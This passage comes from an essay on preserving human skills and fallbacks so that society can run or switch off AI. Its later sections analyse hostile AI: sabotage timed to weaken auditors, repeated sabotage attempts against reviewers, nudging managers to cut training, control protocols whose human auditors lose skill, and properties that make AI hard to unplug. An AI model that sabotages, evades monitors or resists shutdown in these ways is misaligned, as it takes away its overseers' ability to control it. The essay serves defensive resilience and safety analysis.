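*W* + (1 + *λ*)*qK*

Here *W* is the firm's own capital, *K* is the most the insurer can pay, *λ* is the insurer's markup, and *q* is the probability that an audit reveals whether the firm has kept its skill. If *W* is 1, *K* is 4 and there is no markup, the result is 1 without audits, 3 if audits reveal this half the time, and 5 if they always do. Without audits, the result is still 1 if *K* doubles to 8.

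Without an audit, the insured part of the promise costs a skilled firm and an unskilled one the same, so it doesn't show which one is skilled. If the insurer also bases its premium on the whole profession, the skilled firm subsidises the others. In Bauer's example, a skilled firm keeps 49 percent of the benefit from proving its skill when the insurer doesn't audit, and 97 percent when the audit is fully accurate.

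An insurer could look at training records, staff rosters and drill results. For the utility, the best evidence would be a test with planted errors and a recent drill with the AI turned off, because attendance records do not measure what people can do. If clients could see the audit results themselves, they might not need the promise.

Bauer notes that insurers began offering dedicated AI liability cover in 2025 and 2026, with limits of tens of millions, while general liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026. Exclusions leave firms to bear more of the harm, which could encourage them to keep human reserves if they have enough assets to lose. Higher limits do little to preserve human skill unless somebody inspects it. Insurers could also face claims from thousands of customers on the same day if one widely used AI fails.

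### Licences, public money and demanding buyers

If a rule requires every rival to keep a human reserve, none can gain an advantage by dropping it. In the two-firm game, such a rule would raise each firm's profit from 88 to 90. US airlines compete intensely on price, but none can undercut another by using pilots who have not made three landings in the previous 90 days. Such a rule preserves skill only if it covers the right work and somebody checks it. Reactor operators' licences meet both conditions better than the airline rule does.

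Governments can also pay for the reserve, as the United States does for its nuclear weapons designers. If public money covered the reserve's cost of 10 in the two-firm game, neither firm could cut its prices by dropping its reserve. The government would still need to test the people it was paying for, and a later government could stop the payments.

Buyers can require a reserve when they have enough power over their suppliers. The US Navy considered paying two shipyards to keep their submarine designers because, without them, the Navy itself would have had to wait years for a new submarine. Most buyers have less at stake in any one supplier and can't see its reserve. But a group of banks could require every firm that checks their software to pass the same test without AI each year. The firms that passed would then compete on price.

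Firms may resist such requirements even if all of them would gain. Each might want an exemption for itself, or believe that its own AI will not fail. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies which profit from replacing people can use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. A rule would therefore be easier to pass before most firms have dropped their reserves, since afterwards those firms would have to pay to rebuild them.

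### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is the closest thing to a general rule. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being aware of their own tendency to trust these systems too much. Article 26 requires the people who oversee them to have the necessary competence.

Neither article requires a human reserve, and the Act does not specify how people should stay able to work without AI. Suppose a dispatcher at the utility understands what the control software is doing, notices a mistake and has the authority to stop the software. The utility may have met its oversight duty even if nobody in the control room can run the network once the software is off.

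The two articles also do not apply yet. According to National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, which represents Europe's leasing industry, says the rules for high-risk AI built into other products will apply from 2 August 2028.

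Regulators could use the delay to explain what "necessary competence" means. The Act could support a reserve without another change to the law if they said that competence includes passing a regular test without AI. If they instead accept a certificate from a training course on the AI system, firms will be able to comply cheaply while preserving very little unaided skill.

### How Nordic countries protected cash

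Market pressure was driving cash out of use in much of Scandinavia, even though people can fall back on it when card networks or phone apps fail. Banks and shops have to pay to handle cash every day. Each bank saves money by closing its cash services, but losing a working alternative affects the whole country.

Sweden responded with a law, in effect since 2021, that requires the largest banks to provide cash services across the country. No more than 0.3 percent of the population may live over 25 kilometres from a place to withdraw cash. For businesses that need to deposit their takings, the limit is 1.22 percent. Officials can measure whether the banks meet these limits. The law applies to all the large banks together, so none of them can gain an advantage by leaving the others to serve remote areas.

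The Swedish law did not require shops to accept the cash that people withdrew. Norway addressed this gap in October 2024 by strengthening consumers' right to pay in cash. Businesses that sell to consumers from staffed premises generally have to accept it for purchases of up to 20,000 kroner. A human reserve can also fail because one part is missing, such as switches that people can operate by hand.

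These laws are good evidence that governments can make competing firms keep a fallback that most customers seldom use. They are weaker evidence that governments can preserve human skill, because almost anyone can pay with a banknote after years of using a card, and an inspector can count cash machines on a map. To protect a skill, a government would have to pay for regular practice and test whether people still had the skill.

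### Rivalry between states

No regulator can make every government keep a reserve. Rohde argues that when countries treat AI adoption as a contest for national advantage, caution becomes politically harder, even if AI's technical limits and social harms are large. Requiring all of a country's firms to keep reserves could also make its exports more expensive.

In some ways, though, a state has a stronger reason than a firm to keep a reserve. A firm can hope that its AI will not fail in the next few years, but a state has to consider an enemy that would choose the worst moment to disable its AI. A state also can't leave most of the harm to others, because the harm falls on its own people. And a reserve is useful to a government even if its rivals keep none, so the government can act without a treaty.

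Armed forces have sometimes acted on this reasoning. The US Navy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, then resumed the training in the 2010s, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. The skill was easy to restore because people who knew it were still available and the method had not changed. Restoring the ability to run a national power grid without AI could take many years, and a government might not start until a crisis showed that the ability was gone.

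States that buy AI from abroad have another reason to prepare, because a foreign government could cut off their supply without attacking anything. US export controls have already made one leading model temporarily unavailable to some users.

A government can limit the cost to its exporters by choosing where to require a reserve. Electricity networks, water companies and hospitals serve people nearby, so a foreign rival usually can't take their customers by charging less. Losing these services would also do great harm within days. For industries that compete abroad, the government could pay for the reserve from general taxation instead of adding to each firm's costs.

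Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that governments will remain willing to support a human reserve. At present, a state needs its citizens' work and the taxes they pay on it. If most of its revenue came from taxing AI companies' profits, it would depend less on its citizens and have less reason to protect their influence. It might still keep a small military reserve against foreign attack, while letting most people lose the skills to run the services they use every day.

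## Whether a human reserve helps against AI far more capable than people

Even a well-funded human reserve might be of little use against AI far more capable than people. How much it would help depends on what has gone wrong with the AI.

### Unavailable, wrong or hostile AI

The AI that runs the imaginary power utility's network could be loyal but unavailable, for example because a fire has destroyed its data centre. It could be subtly wrong, and slowly let the network drift into a state where one storm would black out a city. Or it could be hostile, which here means that it works against people, though not necessarily out of hatred. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that an AI might seek resources or try to keep running only because this helps it complete some other task.

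| | Loyal but unavailable | Subtly wrong | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual practice | Keeps the service running | Helps once somebody notices the fault | Makes it easier to switch the AI off, if the equipment still works |
| Human-only red teams | Can check a replacement | May find the fault, if people can understand it | May catch some sabotage, but the AI can hide it where they don't look |
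| Reconstruction exercises | Prepare people to replace a system that is gone for good | Prepare people to build a version without the fault | Prepare people to build a version the AI did not write, if they have time and clean tools |
| Protected expert pipeline | Supplies relief crews and successors | Supplies future reviewers | Too slow to help once a conflict starts |

The case for a human reserve is strongest when the AI is loyal but unavailable, because nothing is trying to stop people from taking over its work. The case is weakest against a hostile AI, because each strategy depends on something the AI has left alone, such as the switches, the documents or the phone network.

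People may not know whether a dangerous setting is a mistake or sabotage, or whether an apparent outage is the start of an attack. Manual operation has an advantage here because the dispatchers can take control before anyone has worked out the cause.

### Systems that people have never understood

The most fundamental objection is supersession, the replacement of systems people can run with systems they can't. Suppose the utility comes to depend entirely on the two million home batteries that its software coordinates, and scraps its old power stations because the new network is cheaper and cleaner. Nobody could ever run this network by hand, so the dispatchers would have no manual operation to practise.

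The other strategies fail too. A red team can't tell whether a setting is wrong if no person knows the right one. The utility can't test the team with planted errors either, because only the AI could confirm that they are errors. Engineers in a reconstruction exercise would have to design a different network, and new recruits would have no expert to learn from. Meanwhile, people would be forgetting the old network, and the position paper on a Strategic Human Capacity Reserve warns that such deskilling would make supersession worse.

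Gan and Gan accept this limit. Their method for deciding how much skill to keep assumes that people can contribute useful evidence of their own, and they say it does not show that people would be protected against errors they cannot evaluate. Training more reviewers would not help with such errors.

The objection is decisive against the hope that people could study such a system to check how it works. It is weaker where people can judge the result, as customers can when the power goes out, or where they can do without the system.

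### An attack timed for the weakest moment

Ordinary faults happen regardless of who is on shift, but a hostile AI could choose when to act. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the best checker was at its weakest when the checker first failed after working well for a long time. They point out that a strategic attacker would choose that moment.

A hostile AI could also bring that moment about by being reliable, because an AI that never fails removes the only practice some people get. In *The enrichment paradox*, simulated people without a practice rule ended with a capability of 0.159 out of 1 when the AI occasionally failed and 0.127 when it never did. The difference is small and comes from a model.

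Gan and Gan propose a minimum detection rate that applies on every date. If reviewers can always catch at least half of a specified kind of error without the checker, an attacker gains much less by waiting. But the attacker can still choose a different kind of error, try many times, or produce more work than people can inspect.

The effect of repeated attempts depends on what a single success or failure would lead to. Suppose reviewers catch 99 percent of sabotaged updates, and each attempt is independent. If one success would cause a disaster, an AI that makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of causing it. Now suppose reviewers catch only half, but the AI needs five successes and people shut it down the first time they catch it. Its chance of success is then about 3 percent. A modest reserve could therefore protect well against slow sabotage but provide almost no protection against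 a single fatal act.

The second case also assumes that people recognise a fault they catch as sabotage. But some of the updates they flag would be sound, and some of the real faults would be accidental. A manager who sees such flags every week has little reason to shut down the AI over one more.

Gan and Gan apply the same reasoning to plans for controlling AI that its developers do not trust. In some of these plans, a weaker but trusted model picks out suspicious outputs, and people audit as many as they have time for. Their designers assume that an audit always reveals an attack. If the auditors lose skill, the arrangement becomes less safe even if the trusted model and the audit budget stay the same. To catch 99 percent of attacks while wrongly flagging 5 percent of sound outputs, auditors would need 6.3 times the capability kept by the simulated organisation with the middle checker.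 If they accepted wrongly flagging 20 percent, they would still need about four times as much.

### Years to rebuild and days of food

AI can also act much faster than people can recover, as the 11-day translation of Bun suggests. If the utility's engineers spent a year writing clean control software, a hostile AI that was still running could have rewritten all the software around it many times. Training new experts would take even longer, so in a fast conflict people could use only the skills they already had.

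An AI can also act too fast for people to use the skills they have. At a meeting at the British foreign ministry, officials asked whether people could "just unplug" a dangerous AI. *Un-unpluggability*, an essay prompted by the meeting, points out that a system may gain power so fast that nobody reacts in time, even if someone has access to the switch.

The dependence objection is about what happens if people do switch the AI off. A country might rely on AI to plan planting, order fertiliser, route lorries, stock shops and handle payments. Each of these services needs the others, and all need electricity. A utility can borrow crews from its neighbours if it alone loses its AI, but not if every utility loses AI on the same day. Nobody has shown that a large population could feed itself through such a change, and no AI-off drill has come close to testing it.

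Sienicki and Sienicki add that a society can have the equipment, knowledge and experts it needs and still be unable to bring them together. A thousand people who can run a grain terminal by hand would be of little use if nobody could tell them where to go. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that society could dismantle so much of what it needs to function without AI that going back becomes practically impossible, even if the risks become apparent.

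Dependence could develop before any AI is hostile. A reader's comment on *Un-unpluggability* predicts that people will first come to rely on many narrow systems, until shutting them down is unthinkable even if everyone agrees they have a 1 percent chance of contributing to human extinction. A more general AI could then take over infrastructure people had built for it. *What failure looks like* describes another route, in which training favours patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, and these patterns come to dominate a system and cause sudden breakdowns.

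These accounts are scenarios, and none provides a measured probability. But the objection can succeed even if a switch-off would not kill everyone. A government that expected even a few hundred thousand deaths would probably leave a suspicious AI running.

### Making it affordable to switch AI off

That last point is also the best argument for a reserve. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation with the legal authority and physical means to stop an AI can still find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. Practised people and tested fallbacks reduce what the organisation would lose by stopping.

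A human reserve lets people act on weaker evidence that an AI is hostile, because it reduces the harm done by switching the AI off. Suppose that leaving a hostile AI running would do 10,000 units of harm, and that switching it off would prevent all of that harm but cause 1,000 units of its own. Switching it off is worthwhile only if the chance that it is hostile is above 10 percent. If a reserve cuts the harm of switching off to 50 units, the threshold falls to 0.5 percent. A government that put the chance at 1 percent would then switch the AI off only if it had a reserve. This matters because clear proof of hostility might come too late to be useful.

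A reserve could also make a threat to switch off an AI believable. A supplier that knows a utility cannot last a day without the supplier's AI can ignore the utility's safety complaints or raise the price. The supplier has to take those complaints more seriously if the utility's dispatchers ran the network by hand for 72 hours last month.

A human reserve might also make the AI itself behave better, if the AI responds to the threat of being shut down. This assumes the AI can't remove the threat instead. A hostile AI would have a reason to weaken the reserve first, perhaps by recommending that managers cut the training budget, or to act before people were ready. The threat also has to depend on what the AI does, because it would gain nothing by behaving well if people would switch it off anyway.

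A reserve also removes only one of the obstacles to switching off. *Un-unpluggability* lists six properties that can make an AI hard to stop:

- it gains power quickly
- people do not notice its power or its harmful aims
- it has no single point of failure
- other valuable things depend on it
- it can defend itself, for example with weapons or propaganda
- it copies itself or grows

A reserve reduces people's dependence on AI. It may also help them notice that an AI has a harmful aim, but it does nothing about copies of the AI running in another country. In the numerical example, if switching off the AI prevented only half of the harm because of surviving copies, the threshold with a reserve would double to 1 percent.

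*Un-unpluggability* also asks who the "we" in "can we just unplug it?" would be. Switching off an AI could do little harm to a country and still ruin the company that sells it. The essay also expects people's emotional attachment to AI to cause resistance, perhaps as much as economic dependence does. Skilled dispatchers can keep the power on, but they can't settle whether to switch the AI off, so somebody has to have the authority to decide that before the crisis.

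### Living more simply for a while

People don't have to match AI to survive without it, as long as they can run simpler systems. This answers part of the supersession objection, because people don't need skills they never had if older ones are enough.

A human reserve works only if the simpler system still exists. In the earlier example, the utility had scrapped its old power stations, so a crew that remembered how to run them would have no equipment to use. The reserve therefore has to include physical equipment, and the utility has to reject some designs that would be cheaper to operate.

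Whether a human reserve is enough also depends on how much the population needs. Suppose AI-run farms and transport supply twice as much food as a country needs, and people working without AI could supply 60 percent of that amount, or 1.2 times what the country needs. Years later, the population has grown and farmland has gone to other uses, so the AI-run system supplies only 1.1 times what the country needs. Even if people have kept all their skills and can still supply 60 percent of the system's output, that would be only 0.66 times what the country needs.

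Stored food can cover a gap of that size for a while. Over six months, a 34 percent shortfall uses up about two months of normal supply. Stores and rationing would give people time to expand what they can do by hand, but people would also need seed, fuel and a way to distribute the food without AI.

A plan to fall back on a simpler way of living also depends on the AI staying off. If a hostile AI is still running somewhere, or a rival state keeps its own AI running, a country with slower factories and communications may be easier to defeat.

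### Deploying only what people can check or replace

Society could avoid supersession by refusing to depend on systems that people can neither check nor replace. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* proposes a related limit of building only "Tool AI" that people can control. It accepts systems that combine any two of autonomy, generality and high capability, with more care as the risks grow, but rejects systems that have all three. Under this limit, a narrow AI could be far better than any person at designing batteries, as long as people directed it.

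Being able to check a system protects against different problems than being able to replace it. Under a replacement rule, the utility could use a battery controller that nobody understands, as long as dispatchers regularly ran the network without it. This is fairly cheap and protects customers if the controller becomes unavailable. But a controller with a hidden fault could also pass, since the rule requires only that people could do without it. A checking rule would be much more expensive, because the utility would have to reject any design its reviewers couldn't understand. A checking rule makes most sense where one hidden fault could do permanent harm before anyone could switch to the fallback.

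Either rule means giving up some capability, and the loss grows as AI improves. Keep The Future Human acknowledges that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". It argues that waiting is still better, because people can build more powerful AI later if they learn to do it safely, whereas they may not survive a mistake. This assumes that the benefits will still be available later, which may be true for most of humanity but not for patients who die in the meantime.

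The rule also has to withstand pressure from people who want to use the best system available. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* recalls that earlier researchers expected much more caution with AI than companies have shown. Engineers now connect models to every tool and database they can because this saves time and makes money. A utility that held back would be tempted to do the same at every update, so someone outside the utility would have to enforce the rule.

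### Proofs that a machine can check

People can sometimes verify a result they could never have found. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* predicts that AI will increasingly write software together with a mathematical proof that it does what it should. People first state precisely what the program must do. The AI writes the program and the proof, and a separate, much simpler program checks every step of the proof. If the proof passes, people don't have to trust the AI that wrote it or follow its reasoning.

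This is a strong reply to supersession, and mathematics shows it can work. One person reading 200 lines an hour would need 85,000 hours to read the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a computer has already confirmed the proof. The checking program can be small enough for people to read, like the seed from which programmers build Guix.

But somebody still has to judge whether the AI proved the right statement. A correct proof that the software respects every limit in the equipment database doesn't help if those limits are wrong. Or the utility might ask for proof that the software never disconnects a hospital, but forget to rule out a drop in voltage that stops the hospital's equipment.

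A utility has to write its own statement of what to prove, about a physical network that changes every year, which is harder than starting from an agreed statement, as mathematicians did with the Riemann hypothesis. Keep The Future Human notes that people can already prove simple properties of short programs, such as that a person can shut the program down, and expresses hope that AI will extend this to much larger programs. AI now writes very long proofs, so deciding what to prove is likely to be the harder problem. A proof about software also can't guarantee that an attacker won't cut a cable or persuade an operator to ignore an alarm.

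With proofs, the utility's reserve would therefore need fewer people to read code and more who know the network well enough to notice what a formal statement leaves out. Those people would still need a way to learn the network, and red teams could test them with statements that omit a known danger.

### Resilience without a superintelligence scenario

Some researchers think debates about superintelligence distract from more useful work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They reject the idea that superintelligence will remove these limits, and note that some of the AI industry's strongest critics also hold that idea. They want a broad set of defences, and call resilience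 the most neglected. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they objected to treating AI as a separate species.

Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* makes a similar complaint, although it shares much of the concern about self-improving AI. It argues that people have detailed plans for building and aligning powerful systems but say little about how to prepare society for them.

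This view supports a reserve for outages and ordinary faults, which are likely whether or not AI ever becomes hostile. It gives much less reason to stockpile food against a national switch-off. Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who treat preserving existing professions as a goal in itself, and give resistance to self-driving cars as an example. Their criticism applies to a hospital that refuses useful AI to protect radiologists' jobs, but not to one that keeps some radiologists in practice in case the AI fails.

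Their confidence depends partly on AI remaining weaker at open-ended work than at tasks whose answers are easy to check. In their tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. If AI quickly closes that gap in open-ended work, institutions may have less time to adapt than they expect. But a utility can train its dispatchers without settling this disagreement, since both sides expect AI services to fail sometimes.

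### False confidence

A reserve could do harm if people overestimated its protection and took greater risks as a result. Suppose a government allows an AI only if the expected harm stays below a fixed limit. It believes its new reserve would cut the harm from a hostile AI by 90 percent, so it permits systems that are ten times as likely to be hostile. If the reserve cuts the harm by only half, the expected harm is five times what it was before the government had a reserve.

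Successful drills could encourage this mistake. Most AI-off drills test what happens when AI is unavailable but not hostile. The switches work, the gauges are accurate and nobody is jamming the phones. Passing such a drill doesn't show how a crew would do against an AI that had falsified the gauges, but a minister may hear only that the country "can run without AI".

Adding a reserve to other safeguards does not necessarily solve the problem. Dung and Mai point out that the success of the common strategy of using several imperfect protections against harmful AI depends on the extent to which those protections fail together. People with paper diagrams can probably keep working when a software fault disables an AI monitor. But if the people and the monitor rely on the same false sensor readings, they count as one protection.

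People can also be falsely confident when they have no real reserve. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, the proposal for testing chemical plants without AI, warns that a plant could keep its manual procedures while losing the practical ability to use them. A drill that goes badly would at least give managers good reason to be less confident.

An organisation could reduce the danger by running a different kind of drill for hostile AI. At the utility, a human red team could play the AI's part in a simulator. The team would choose the worst night of the year, falsify some readings, send dispatchers plausible instructions from a senior manager's account, and disable one of the fallbacks the crew expected to use. The crew would probably fail several times. Passing would show only that the crew could cope with tricks people had thought of, and an AI far more capable than the red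 team might think of others.
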